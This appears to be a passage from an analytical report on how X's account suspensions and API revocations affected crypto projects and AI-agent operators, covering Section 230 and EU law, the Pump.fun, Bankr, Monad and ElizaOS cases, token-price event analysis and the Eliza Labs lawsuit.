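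So X's terms do not make suspension a way to confiscate money, whether X holds it or it is on a blockchain. X runs the service and writes its terms, and a court could presumably order it to hold a balance, but an ordinary wallet usually has no company behind it that a court could order to do the same. An agent that held its own wallet key could pay for servers, but it could not cash a cheque from X, which needs a payee with a name, a postal address and a bank account.

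### When X has to give a reason

The legal limits on suspension depend on where the operator lives, and the United States has few. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for what other people publish on them, and courts have extended that protection to decisions to remove posts or accounts.

The closest precedent involves Jeremy Ryan, who also depended on X to sell crypto assets, in his case NFTs (tokens that record ownership of items such as digital art). X suspended seven of his accounts, and he sued, arguing among other things that X had broken its contract, interfered with his business and taken his property. Goldman's *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* reports that a federal judge in California rejected his claims in two rulings, in September and December 2024. The judge held that suspending accounts is a publisher's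 decision, which Section 230 protects, and that X's terms allow it to stop serving a user for any reason or none.

Ryan also objected that X had used an AI system to moderate his accounts. The judge found nothing in the law that removes the protection when software makes the decision. X can therefore let AI detect and suspend AI accounts without weakening its legal position.

Goldman, who teaches internet law, agrees with the outcome but doubts that the contract ruling is consistent with two recent decisions by the federal appeals court above that judge. In one, the court allowed a user's claim that Meta had promised to prevent fraudulent advertising, because the claim rested on a specific promise. An operator with X's written approval for an AI reply bot would have something closer to a promise than Ryan had. Ryan's separate claim that he had relied on X's promises failed because he could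 not identify any promise not to suspend him, not because of Section 230. But approval to run a bot is not a promise to keep it running, and the clause about "any or no reason" would still be an obstacle.

A second obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects a platform's editorial choices from government interference. In June 2025, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta and X, holding that both protections applied to the suspension and restriction of accounts (Goldman, *Facebook and Twitter Defeat Account Termination Lawsuit*). The plaintiff, Cara Castronuova, had said that the restrictions harmed her journalism, political campaign and property business (Midpage, *Castronuova v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025). Lost income does not seem to affect whether the protections apply. Eliza Labs, the company behind ElizaOS, instead sued X under competition law.

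The European Union's Digital Services Act gives operators more procedural protection. A platform that suspends an account, limits its reach or stops its payments for breaking the platform's terms must give the holder a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the term the platform relied on, any use of automation in making the decision, and the ways to challenge it. X told Ryan only that one or more of his accounts "broke the X Rules", which would probably fall short of that standard.

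The holder then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse a decision that proves unfounded, and it cannot leave complaints entirely to software. A holder who is still unhappy can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. The Act also requires platforms to apply their terms proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. An operator in France who forgot the "Automated" label could argue that a permanent ban was excessive, and would at least learn what to fix.

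These duties cover users who live or have their business in the EU, so Ayrey, in New Zealand, probably could not have relied on them. The Act also doesn't require platforms to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, and its preamble lists bots and fake accounts as typical ways of spreading it. That exception should not cover a single labelled lighthouse keeper account that posts about LAMP once a day, but it might cover many unlabelled ones.

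## Short suspensions of Pump.fun, Bankr and Monad, and what prices did

X has suspended several well-known cryptocurrency accounts and restored them within hours or days without publishing a reason. It suspended Pump.fun in June 2025, the trading agent Bankr in October 2025 and the blockchain project Monad in April 2026. Only Bankr is an AI agent. The other two are run by people, but they also depended on X for attention, and Monad's token has published prices for the day of the suspension.

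### Pump.fun's day without an account

On 16 June 2025, X suspended the accounts of Pump.fun and its co-founder, Alon Cohen. According to The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun's*, X suspended at least 19 other crypto accounts along with them. These included the trading tools GMGN, BullX and Bloom Trading, as well as ElizaOS, which stayed off X for much longer. Pump.fun and Cohen got their accounts back after nearly 24 hours, according to CoinGape's *pump fun and founder return to x following account suspension*.

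*X suspends Pump.fun, dozens of meme coin-linked accounts without explanation* (Roy, 2025) lists three theories from users about the cause: unauthorized use of X's API, offensive livestreams on Pump.fun and pressure from regulators. The API theory is the most specific. A developer pointed out that Pump.fun used a tool called "Twitter Tracker" to monitor posts, profile changes and follows, and guessed that the tool relied on an unofficial API. X was charging up to $42,000 a month for official access, so companies had a reason to avoid paying. The livestream theory might explain Pump.fun's suspension, but hardly explains why X also suspended trading tools.

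Pump.fun's website kept working throughout, as The Block's *Pump.fun and founder Alon's accounts banned on X alongside other memecoin services* (2025) reported that evening. A BeInCrypto article that appears to date from spring 2025 said around 30,000 new tokens were created on the site each day. If that pace held, users created tens of thousands of tokens while Pump.fun had no account on X. An agent with a token on Pump.fun could also have kept collecting creator fees.

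Pump.fun had earned nearly $700 million when the suspension began. By 20 August its lifetime revenue was $800.7 million, according to The Block's *Pump.fun surpasses $800 million in lifetime revenue* (2025). The increase averaged about $1.6 million a day, compared with $3.7 million a day in January, when the site reportedly took in more than $116 million.

The suspension is a poor explanation for the difference, because one bad day would barely change a nine-week total. Pump.fun's more serious problem that summer was a rival launchpad, which had overtaken it by 6 July, according to The Block's *LetsBONK dethrones Pump.fun with higher daily memecoin volume, token launches* (2025). The data firm Dune found that for five straight days the rival accounted for over 60% of new tokens and earned more than twice Pump.fun's revenue.

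Pump.fun was still planning its own token in June 2025, so there was no token price to react to the suspension. A launchpad's revenue can also change greatly for reasons other than a suspension. The Block's *Pump.fun activity craters 80% in three months* (2026) reports that Pump.fun's revenue averaged $800,000 a day in early June 2026, down from $4.8 million, and attributes the decline to traders moving to perpetual futures (bets on a price that have no expiry date).

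### Bankr sends its users elsewhere

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by sending it messages, such as a request to buy a certain token. They can do this in public on X or on Farcaster, a social network that no single company controls. Bankr therefore uses X to take customers' orders as well as for publicity.

Bankr launched on Telegram on 9 October 2025, and within hours both Telegram and X had suspended it. X gave no reason for suspending it. The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025) reports that X restored the account within hours, while Telegram was still blocking the bot the next morning. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, suspected that Telegram thought the bot had broken its terms of service, but said the team had read those terms thoroughly before the launch.

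Supporters started a #FreeBankr campaign and tagged X's managers. The founder could still post on X and directed users to Bankr's own terminal, Farcaster, Coinbase's Base App and the messaging network XMTP. Customers who had only used Bankr on X could find out the same day where to trade. The Block gives no figures for Bankr's usage or revenue before or after the suspension, so it is unclear how many did so. The suspension would have disrupted an agent much more if it took orders only on X and X had also suspended its operator.

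Bankr has a token, BNKR, but its published prices are too far apart in time to show the effect of a suspension that lasted a few hours in October. CoinMarketCap's *BankrCoin price* shows it at $0.00016 in December 2025, 86% below its July high. Those two prices don't establish that the suspension caused the fall, because the wider market was falling too. Bloomberg's *Crypto Reels From a $200 Billion Crash as Casino Crowd Moves On* (2025) dates the start of a general slump to early October and reports that an index of 50 smaller tokens lost nearly 70% over the year. CryptoSlate gives BNKR's record high as $0.00122 on 10 February 2026, four months after the suspension, so any damage from the suspension evidently did not stop the token from reaching a new high.

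### Monad's 9%

Monad is a blockchain built for speed. People use its token, MON, to pay transaction fees, so MON is not a memecoin, though its price depends partly on attention. X suspended Monad's official account on 28 April 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *Social Media Platform X Suspends Official Account of L1 Blockchain Project Monad* (2026) reported that the suspension had lasted several hours and that neither side had explained it. X restored the account the same week, after an appeal to its support staff, according to the newsletter The Monad Pulse (2026).

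Crowdfund Insider also reported that MON had fallen roughly 9% in 24 hours, to about $0.029, and presented this as the market's response to the suspension. *MON Falls 7.8% In 24 Hours* (Zeiler, 2026) seems to describe the same fall, but it attributed the fall to competition from other blockchains and did not mention the suspension. Neither article tested its explanation.

### Working out an abnormal return

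Economists deal with this problem by calculating an abnormal return, which is the token's return minus the return one would have expected from the market that day:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The simplest estimate of the expected return is whatever the wider market did. A better one allows for the fact that some tokens swing more than others:

expected return = α + β × market return

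Here α is the token's usual drift, and β is how far its price tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The analyst estimates both from days before the event could have affected the price.

Zeiler reports that MON lost 7.82% against the dollar, 6.78% against bitcoin and 5.79% against SOL. Because MON lost less against bitcoin and SOL than against the dollar, both must have fallen against the dollar too. Bitcoin's return was 0.9218 / 0.9322 − 1, or −1.12%, and SOL's was 0.9218 / 0.9421 − 1, or −2.15%.

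MON's abnormal return was −7.82 − (−1.12) = −6.70% measured against bitcoin and −5.67% measured against SOL. If MON normally moved 1.5 times as far as SOL (a figure invented for illustration), its expected return would have been −3.23% and its abnormal return −4.59%. The market therefore probably accounts for some of the fall, but most of it remains unexplained.

How unusual a fall of about 6% is depends on how much MON normally moves in a day. *Monad Historical Results Price Data* lists 31 daily changes from 6 June to 6 July 2026. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing, is about 3.3%. MON moved by more than 5% on three of those days, and its worst fall was 5.8%. The abnormal return on 28 April was between 1.7 and 2.1 of these standard deviations, close to the conventional threshold of about two for statistical significance. But MON seems to have been more volatile in the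 spring. Headlines collected by FX Empire include a 17% gain in 24 hours on 10 April, so a 6% fall that month was probably less unusual than the summer figures suggest.

The timing also makes it harder to blame the suspension. The table adds readings from Zeiler's *Monad Trades Near $0.031* (2026), *Monad Draws Fresh Interest As MON Token Records $74M In Daily Volume* (2026) and *Monad Posts Mild Decline But Holds $327M Cap As Developer Activity Builds* (2026).

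| Date | Price of MON | Change over previous 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | $0.0309 | +0.65% |
| 28 April, Zeiler's reading | $0.0294 | −7.82% |
| 28 April, another reading | $0.0285 | −6.9% |
| 29 April | $0.0276 | −2.69% |

Working backwards from the two readings on 28 April puts MON's price a day before each at about $0.0319 and $0.0306. If the lower reading came later, as the next day's price suggests, MON had already dropped about 4% during 27 April, before the suspension. Crowdfund Insider also wrote that MON had "extended recent losses". It gives only the date of the suspension, while Zeiler's article is timed at 7:28 on the 28th. If X acted after that time, the suspension cannot have caused the 7.8% fall.

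### One event and no control

Even with perfect timing, an analyst cannot tell from a single abnormal return whether the suspension moved the price or something else that happened to Monad that day did, such as a large holder selling or a rumour spreading. Ideally, the analyst would compare MON with a token that was identical except that X had not suspended its account. Bitcoin and SOL are rough substitutes because they show how the wider market moved but not the effect of other events at Monad.

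Tokens also crash for no apparent reason. In June 2026, MemeCore's token fell from $2.62 to $0.82 in one night, with most of the drop occurring within five minutes. Morningstar's *Crypto token plunges 70%, taking market cap below $1 billion* reported no obvious cause. If X had suspended MemeCore's account that evening, almost everyone would have blamed X for the crash.

Averaging over more suspensions would make an effect easier to detect. If each has random noise of 3.3%, the average of 16 independent suspensions has noise of only about 0.8%, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of events, and an effect of 5% would be easy to see. The suspensions in the June 2025 wave may not be independent, because the accounts belonged to one industry and lost access on the same day, so a single piece of bad news could have hit all of their tokens at once. Reporters are also more likely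 to write about a suspension when a price has fallen, so the published cases are a biased sample. The same problems apply to the fall in the token KAITO after X banned paid-posting apps in January 2026.

Like GOAT, MON later fell much further without any known suspension that could explain it. DefiLlama's *Monad (MON) Price* dates MON's record low, $0.00914, to 24 November 2026, nearly seven months after X restored the account. That was 69% below the price Zeiler reported for the day of the suspension.

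### How far memecoins fall anyway

Memecoins are riskier than MON. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, compared the prices of 20,327 memecoins in mid-October 2024 and mid-January 2025. About 34% had fallen, 34% had risen and 32% had not traded. Among those that fell, the median loss was 28%. About 11% of the whole sample lost more than half their value, and about 5% lost more than 80%.

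These figures probably make memecoins look better than they were. The three months included a boom, and GOAT peaked midway through. Mongardini and Mei also had to leave out about 11,000 tokens that had no price because nobody maintained a trading pool for them. *MemeChain* (2026), which seems to use the same original collection of 31,811 tokens, found that 47% had no transactions after 15 December 2024. Almost 6% stopped trading within a day of launch.

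AI agents' tokens did worse over a longer period. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that they fell 93% on average between October 2024 and November 2025, while SOL fell 54% from its peak. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports a 36% loss over 17 months for an early group of projects. That figure measures the group's total value, so a few big projects can obscure many failures among small ones. In that study's wider sample, the top 1% of tokens made up 58% of the value. The 93% figure is probably the better guide for a typical agent with a small token.

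A token that fell steadily by 93% over a year would lose about 0.7% of its value a day, or 20% a month. This decline hardly matters when measuring the effect of a suspension of a few hours, where the main problem is random daily price changes. Over six months, the token would lose about 74%, so an analyst who ignored the decline would blame a long suspension for a loss that was likely to happen anyway.

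New tokens do even worse. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) found that about 0.6% of Pump.fun's tokens attracted enough money to leave the bonding curve, and The Block put the rate at 0.26% for one week in June 2026. On a similar launchpad on another blockchain, 99.6% of the 458,174 tokens studied in *Names without information* (2026) did not leave the curve within 30 days. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 200,443 launches on Pump.fun in less than four days that September. Among those with complete records, 53% never held more than 1 SOL. If X suspends an agent the day after it launches a token and the token fails, the suspension isn't needed to explain the failure.

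### Prices and volumes that insiders can fake

Mongardini and Mei also examined the 707 memecoins that more than doubled during their study, and found signs of manipulation in 82.6% of them. One common method was wash trading, in which the same people buy and sell a token among themselves to make it look popular. To detect it, they looked for days when trading volume rose more than 500% while the price moved less than 5%, then checked whether particular wallets had bought and sold almost identical amounts that day.

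Another method is to make a small purchase of a coin whose liquidity pool is nearly empty, which can raise the price sharply. Of the 47 memecoins in the study with a stated market value above $1 billion, more than half had less than $1,000 in their pools. One, called catgirl, had a stated value of $151 billion.

The 82.6% figure applies only to the biggest winners, and it counts tokens rather than trades. One of the paper's descriptions also includes concentrated ownership among the signs, which is suspicious but does not prove that anyone manipulated the price. Mongardini and Mei cite older work by Victor and Weintraud for the share of trading that is fake. That work found that wash trades made up as much as 35% of token volume on certain exchanges, but it covered Ethereum tokens and may not carry over to today's launchpads.

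Gafarov found 23,710 groups of wallets that appeared to act together, but avoids the word "manipulation" because a blockchain does not record intentions. The groups' members bought earlier than other people and took out more money, while late buyers as a whole lost money. An outsider who copied the groups' purchases would have lost money under all 32 versions of the strategy that Gafarov tested.

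Coordinated trading can make a suspension's effect look larger or smaller than it was. A group that holds much of an agent's token may sell in response to the suspension, and the price would then drop sharply even if ordinary fans kept their tokens. Or the group could trade with itself to keep the volume up while real buyers left. The operator would still collect creator fees on those trades, but if she made the trades herself, she would only get back part of what she had paid.

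## The six-month suspension of ElizaOS

X suspended ElizaOS's account in June 2025, and the account did not return until the end of December. This is the longest test so far of how a token fares while its project is missing from X. Pump.fun, Bankr and Monad all got their accounts back before any gradual damage could appear. X also suspended ElizaOS's founder, Shaw Walters. Neither his account nor the project's spoke as an AI character, so the case is better evidence about attention and token prices than about the income of a single agent.

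Developers build an agent with the open-source ElizaOS software by writing a file that describes a character, connecting it to a language model, and adding plugins that let the agent post on X, chat on Discord or trade from a wallet. *Eliza* (2025), the technical paper on the software, presents it as the first agent framework designed around "web3", a loose name for services built on blockchains. Eliza Labs, the company behind ElizaOS, opened a launchpad called auto.fun in April 2025.

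The project's token launched on Solana in October 2024 as AI16Z, a play on a16z, the nickname of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The project renamed itself ElizaOS in January 2025 after the firm asked it to change its name, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X*. The token's market value peaked at $2.4 billion that month. The token kept its old name until November.

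### When X acted, and why

X suspended the two accounts on 9 June 2025 or just before. A team member confirms that both accounts are gone in ElizaOS's (2025) summary of its Discord conversations for 9 June. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for the same date still lists recent posts by both accounts, so the suspensions were probably recent.

Press reports give later dates for the suspension. BitcoinEthereumNews' *ElizaOS X Accounts Suspended Amid AI Botnet Concerns* gives 11 June, and The Defiant listed ElizaOS among the accounts that X suspended alongside Pump.fun on 16 June. ElizaOS had already been off X for a week by then, although X may have had similar reasons for suspending all the accounts.

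The most likely reason for the suspensions is scraping, which means using software to collect data from a website instead of paying for access through the API. According to ElizaOS's records, Walters told the Discord on 20 June that X was probably worried about scraping, and that the team had assured X it did not scrape or sell X's data. But ElizaOS's briefing that day linked the suspensions to a scraper component that the team had since removed. Three days later, ElizaOS noted that the project's code for connecting to X had gone offline, possibly at X's request. These statements can all be true if the software contained a scraper that other developers could use, while Eliza Labs itself sold no data. Such a scraper could plausibly break X's ban on automation outside the API.

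According to ElizaOS's log for 10 June, Walters expected from previous experience to be back within seven to ten days, but it took about 29 weeks.

### What carried on without X

The programmers hardly paused, releasing version 1.0.8 by 10 June and version 1.0.9 by 15 June. Walters said on 20 June that version 2 was complete. The project kept its Discord, Telegram groups and website, and on 11 June ElizaOS told people looking for news that Walters was active on Farcaster. Another team member suggested using the time to expand to TikTok and YouTube.

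None of these replaced the audience on X, where the project's account had 149,000 followers according to ElizaOS's briefing for 15 June. Version 2 was finished, but Walters held back the announcement until X restored the accounts. The suspension also hid years of posts, and a team member looked for a new place to host an archive of them. When Walters returned, he wrote "We almost died" and said the work had been "really really hard without X."

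X's suspension of Eliza Labs did not shut down the agents that other people had built with Eliza Labs' software. On 19 June, ElizaOS reported that version 1.0.7 still worked with X's free API plan if the developer turned off replies. An agent could therefore keep promoting its token on X while Eliza Labs could not post there.

Agents on the free plan could no longer reply to strangers, which was how Truth Terminal had become popular. The next plan cost $200 a month, more than a quarter of the roughly $720 it would cost to run an agent's model, going by Qu and colleagues' figure. In December, developers were still discussing that price as an obstacle, and some were considering other networks.

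### Putting two tokens on one scale

In November 2025, during the suspension, the project replaced its AI16Z token with ELIZAOS and gave holders six new tokens for each old one. The total supply rose from 1.1 billion to 11 billion, according to Le (2026), in *ElizaOS Token Collapses After Treasury-Draining Lawsuit Settlement*. The apparent 96% fall on a price chart is therefore between the prices of two different tokens, $0.17 for AI16Z on 15 June and $0.0064 for ELIZAOS at the end of December.

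The new prices need one of two conversions:

value of one original AI16Z = 6 × price of ELIZAOS

value of the whole supply = 11 billion × price of ELIZAOS

The first figure is for someone who held AI16Z throughout and swapped it, and the second is for the market's valuation of the whole project. They differ because 40% of the new supply did not go to the old holders, whose 1.1 billion tokens became 6.6 billion at a rate of six to one.

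The table below combines the values that The Defiant reported for January and August, the price in ElizaOS's briefing for 15 June, and later prices from BitcoinEthereumNews' *ElizaOS Token Surges Over 150% as X Restores Banned Accounts*. Prices marked "about" were calculated from the reported market values or percentage changes.

| Date | Quoted price | Value of one original AI16Z | Value of whole supply | Accounts on X |
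|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 peak | About $2.18 | $2.18 | $2.4 billion | Active |
| 15 June 2025 | $0.17 | $0.17 | $187 million | Suspended |
| Late August 2025 | About $0.09 | $0.09 | $100 million | Suspended |
| November 2025 peak | $0.039 | $0.23 | $429 million | Suspended |
| Just before restoration | About $0.0026 | $0.015 | $28 million | Suspended |
| Just after restoration | $0.0064 | $0.038 | $70 million | Restored |

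BitcoinEthereumNews puts the market value after restoration at $48 million instead of $70 million, presumably because only about 7.5 billion tokens were in circulation. A holder's stake lost 77% of its value between 15 June and the end of December.

### What the fall can show

The token had lost 92% of its January value by 15 June, less than a week after the suspension, but nearly all of that loss almost certainly came before the suspension. Discord members complained on 10 June that the token was doing worse than its competitor Virtuals, but there is no mention of a crash in the logs for those days.

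From 15 June to late August, the token lost another 47%. Agents' tokens lost an average of 93% in about a year, and a token falling at that pace would have lost only slightly less, 42%, over the same eleven weeks. This comparison is crude, since the average covers good months as well as bad ones, but it suggests that the suspension had no large effect that summer.

One of the sharpest drops came in late July, when the token fell 30% in a day. By then the accounts had been suspended for more than six weeks, and their status had not changed. According to ElizaOS's briefing for 25 July, holders were frustrated about the token's design and its lack of uses. A month earlier, ElizaOS had reported suspicions that the project's DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group whose token holders vote on how to use shared funds, was selling tokens. Either concern could have led people to sell,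 whether or not the project was on X.

The November peak fits less well with the idea that a project needs X to keep its price up. While both accounts were still suspended, the six ELIZAOS that holders received for each AI16Z were briefly worth $0.23, more than the $0.17 that one AI16Z was worth in mid-June. But a new token's first prices can be based on very little trading, so few holders may have been able to sell at the peak.

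ELIZAOS then lost about 93% in less than two months, partly because smaller tokens slumped generally that autumn and partly because of the migration. If the market's valuation of the project had stayed the same, the extra 40% of supply would have cut the value of an old holding by 40%. Le writes that the larger supply weighed on the price and on holders' confidence. In December a team member blamed the collapse on heavy selling, lower trading volume and an unfinished migration that had left the market short of liquidity, according to ElizaOS.

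As a rough estimate, a token that started at $0.17 in mid-June and fell at the typical rate for agent tokens would have been worth about $0.040 by the end of December, and a 40% dilution would have reduced that to $0.024. ElizaOS's token was actually worth about $0.015 just before restoration, 36% less. The suspension may explain some or all of this gap, but so may the botched swap or the suspected sales. The gap would disappear if the assumed rate of decline were slightly faster.

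### The jump when the accounts came back

Walters was back on X by 30 December. ElizaOS's briefing for that day cites Discord members who put the token's rise at about 120%. MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025) reports a rise of more than 150% within 24 hours, and BitcoinEthereumNews reports a peak gain of over 175%. The figures probably differ because the sources checked the price at different times.

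The 120% rise is better evidence than any of the falls, because it was sudden and far too large for an ordinary day in the wider market to explain. Correcting for market movements, which matters so much for Monad's 9%, would barely change it.

But as soon as the accounts returned, Walters hosted a live audio discussion on X about Jeju, a planned computing network on which ELIZAOS would have a use. He also announced that the software framework and the migration were finished. Without this news, the price might have moved much less. However, the suspension had prevented him from telling a large audience about new plans, so the announcements were not entirely separate from the restoration.

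The end of the company's lawsuit against X is a weaker explanation for the jump, because both sides had asked the court on 23 December, a week earlier, to dismiss the case. However, many traders may not have noticed until Walters reappeared.

The market was also very small by then, with the tokens in circulation worth about $19 million just before the restoration. The team had already complained about thin liquidity. Modest buying can add $29 million of paper value in such a market, and the buyers may have been traders betting on the news rather than returning supporters.

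If the absence from X explained the whole 150% jump in price, the token should have lost about 60% of its value at some point during the suspension, since a 150% rise reverses a 60% fall. A loss that size in the first week would have meant a price of roughly $0.42 before the suspension, and Discord members would surely have discussed it more than anything else. It is more plausible that the loss was gradual, as people stopped hearing about the project and fewer of them bought the token. Such a loss would be hard to distinguish from the decline that was happening anyway.

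X could not take the project's treasury. The money lasted until Walters spent the remainder to settle an investors' class action and declared the token dead, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

### Eliza Labs v. X Corp.

Eliza Labs and Walters sued X in federal court in San Francisco on 27 August 2025. They alleged that X had pressed them to buy an "Enterprise License" for $50,000 a month and had suspended them after they declined. They also claimed that X had kept asking for technical information while it considered their appeal and had used what it learned to launch its own AI characters. In their filing, quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025), they accused X of acting "with the intent to restrain competition for launching AI Agents" on its platform.

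*Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations* (Agraz, 2025) summarizes the two main claims. The fraud claim alleged that X had obtained information under false pretences during the talks. The antitrust claim concerned X's control over access to its users. The plaintiffs called the licence demand "a pretextual barrier" meant to keep out nonprofits, small developers and open-source competitors (quoted in MLex, 2025).

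The antitrust claim would have been difficult to win. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant has monopoly power in some market, and X has plenty of competitors among social networks. Eliza Labs therefore focused on agents that run on X, where X controls everything. But American courts seldom accept a single company's product as a whole market, and they rarely force a company to do business with a competitor. Eliza Labs could have replied that X had welcomed developers for years and changed its terms only when it had agents of its own to sell. Courts have sometimes given weight to that kind of reversal.

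Section 230 was another obstacle, as it had been for Jeremy Ryan. Eliza Labs argued in advance that the suspension was a "calculated and cunning" attempt to undermine a competitor rather than a publishing decision, according to PYMNTS. If a judge had accepted this argument, other operators would have had a way to challenge suspensions by platforms that compete with them.

The plaintiffs asked for the immediate return of the account and more than $75,000 in damages, according to CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization*. That sum is a standard threshold for bringing certain cases in federal court, so it doesn't measure what the suspension cost them.

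X maintained that it had acted against breaches of its terms of service. In court, the two sides mostly argued over where the case should be heard. X's terms require users to bring disputes in Texas, and in October the California judge enforced that clause. Eliza Labs had failed to show the "grave inconvenience" needed to override it, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). Any operator in the United States who sues X can expect it to make the same argument.

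Eliza Labs filed a revised complaint in November that also named xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and asked the court to move the case again. The parties soon agreed to drop all claims, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025). MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reported on 29 December that the Texas court had dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice, meaning that Eliza Labs cannot bring them again. Walters had his account back by 30 December.

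The timing strongly suggests a settlement in which X returned the accounts and Eliza Labs gave up its claims. No judge decided whether X had monopoly power, whether it had deceived Eliza Labs or whether Section 230 protected it, so the case sets no precedent for other operators. It suggests, though, that a lawsuit can get an account back after months of polite messages have failed.

### What was the $50,000 for?

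There are two versions of the demand. According to the complaint, X began pushing the enterprise licence in the weeks before the suspension. On the project's Discord in mid-June, people described $50,000 a month as the price of getting the account back. Both may be true, but the second would be more troubling. Quoting a high price for an API is a commercial offer, whereas lifting a suspension in return for payment means excusing, for money, a violation the company had considered serious enough to punish.

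The $50,000 price does not seem to have been set specifically for Eliza Labs, because X was already charging other companies tens of thousands of dollars a month for enterprise access. It is less clear whether Eliza Labs needed an enterprise plan, since X also offered access for $200 a month.

Eliza Labs said on 11 June that it had already bought access to X's official API, and within days it had updated its X plugin for the $200 plan. PYMNTS, drawing on Reuters, reports a demand for the enterprise licence but does not report that the company bought it. The December agreement may have included a licence, but MLex's summaries do not give its terms. On 30 December, members of the project's Discord were still asking what had happened to the lawsuit.

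### A platform with AI characters of its own

X has a stake in disputes about AI accounts. xAI, which bought X in March 2025, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on the platform. In July 2025, about a month after the suspension, xAI released Ani, a companion character that people can talk to. Eliza Labs presented Ani as the product of what X had learned from Eliza Labs.

Evidence from before the lawsuit supports part of this account. According to ElizaOS's briefing for 25 July, X was asking additional questions about the framework. Walters later said that X's requests had grown into "max extraction". He said X demanded documentation and implementation details in return for reinstatement, then stopped replying.

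The questions also have an innocent explanation, since X needed to know how the software worked to decide whether it still scraped data. The claim that X copied Ani from ElizaOS has several weaknesses. ElizaOS is open source, so xAI could have read the code without asking anyone. A month is a short time to build a product from someone else's ideas, and the alleged questioning went on through August, after Ani was out. The products also differ, since Ani is a character for consumers and ElizaOS is a toolkit for developers.

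X's suspension of trading tools that June also suggests a dispute about data access, since those tools did not compete with Ani. The length of ElizaOS's suspension is harder to explain that way. Pump.fun got its account back in a day. Eliza Labs had removed the scraper, paid for the API and answered X's questions by late July, but its account was still suspended. Competition is one possible reason. X may also have worried that thousands of developers would keep using the old code, and once Eliza Labs had sued, X's lawyers had a reason to keep the accounts suspended to use in bargaining.

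X's commercial interests make it harder to rely on platforms to restrain AI agents that raise money, partly because X can suspend an outside agent for conduct that it permits in its own. X requires approval for outside bots that write replies with AI, while its own bot, Grok, replies to users all day. Even a well-founded suspension then looks like an attack on a competitor, which gives the agent's supporters a grievance to spread and its operator an argument to use in court.

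The other problem is that X earns money from the access it would have to withdraw. If ElizaOS could have regained its account by paying $50,000 a month, a fee like that would stop the poorest agents and let the richest continue. An agent with only a few hundred dollars in creator fees could not pay it, while the Fartcoin that Truth Terminal's foundation sold was worth enough at market price to cover it for about 36 years.

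## Revoking API access: the January 2026 ban on paid-posting apps

On 15 January 2026, X withdrew API access from crypto apps that paid people to post. Unlike the suspensions of Pump.fun, Bankr and ElizaOS, which targeted accounts, this ban targeted software. The apps were not AI characters, but the case helps show which kinds of income a platform can and can't stop by cutting off software.

### How software posts on X

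A program that posts through X's API needs permission from both X and the account holder. The developer registers the app with X and describes what it will do. The account holder then approves the app through OAuth, a common standard that, according to X's *OAuth FAQ*, lets an app act for people without their passwords. The app receives an access token, a string of characters it sends with each request, so X can tell which app is posting and for whom. X's *Authentication methods* also describes a token that belongs to the app alone and gives access only to public information.

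An access token lasts two hours by default, according to X's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE*. If the account holder agrees to longer access, the app also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking again. An agent can therefore keep posting long after a single approval, unless X stops accepting the app's tokens.

An operator with one character usually both registers an app and approves it for her own bot. A company that hosts characters for hundreds of customers can register one app and ask each customer to approve it. X forbids developers from registering several apps for the same purpose, so the company cannot spread its customers across many apps to limit the damage if X revokes one.

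Rate limits cap how many requests an app or an account can make in a given period, and requests over the limit fail until the period ends. Czuryszkiewicz (2026) found one page on X that allowed 100 posts per account every 15 minutes and another that allowed 200. Even the lower limit allows 9,600 posts a day, far more than a character needs. Since May 2026, according to OpenTweet, X has separately limited unverified accounts to 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, whether a person or a program writes them.

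Posting through the API is also cheap. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) describes the switch to charging developers for what they use. X's Japanese-language developer changelog, *変更履歴*, lists the price from 20 April 2026 as $0.015 for a post and $0.20 for a post with a link. A character that posted 20 times a day would pay about $9 a month, or $120 if every post linked to its token's page. Either sum is small compared with the roughly $720 its model might cost to run.

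However, the cheap plan is meant for hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users, and Duong notes that commercial users still need an Enterprise plan. X's *Developer Agreement* (2025) lets X review a developer's use at any time and require the developer to change tiers. X could therefore tell the operator of a profitable agent to buy the kind of licence that Eliza Labs said would have cost it $50,000 a month.

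### Revocation compared with suspension

Under the same agreement, X can suspend API access immediately and without notice if it reasonably believes a developer has broken the terms or exposed X to legal risk, or if serving the developer no longer makes commercial sense. X can also end the agreement for any reason. The agreement limits X's total liability to $50.

Suppose 500 operators each run an AI character through one hosting company's app, and one of the characters is the lighthouse keeper who praises LAMP. If X revokes the app's access, automatic posting stops for all 500 characters at once. The characters keep their profiles, followers and old posts, and each operator can still log in and post by hand. If X instead suspends the lighthouse keeper's account, its operator loses the profile and the audience, while the other 499 characters keep posting automatically.

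| | API revocation | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Automated posts | Stop on every account that relies on the app | Stop on one account |
| Posts by hand | Continue | Stop |
| Profile, followers and old posts | Remain | Disappear from X |
| Other accounts that use the app | Lose automated posting | Carry on |
| Tokens in the wallet | Remain | Remain |

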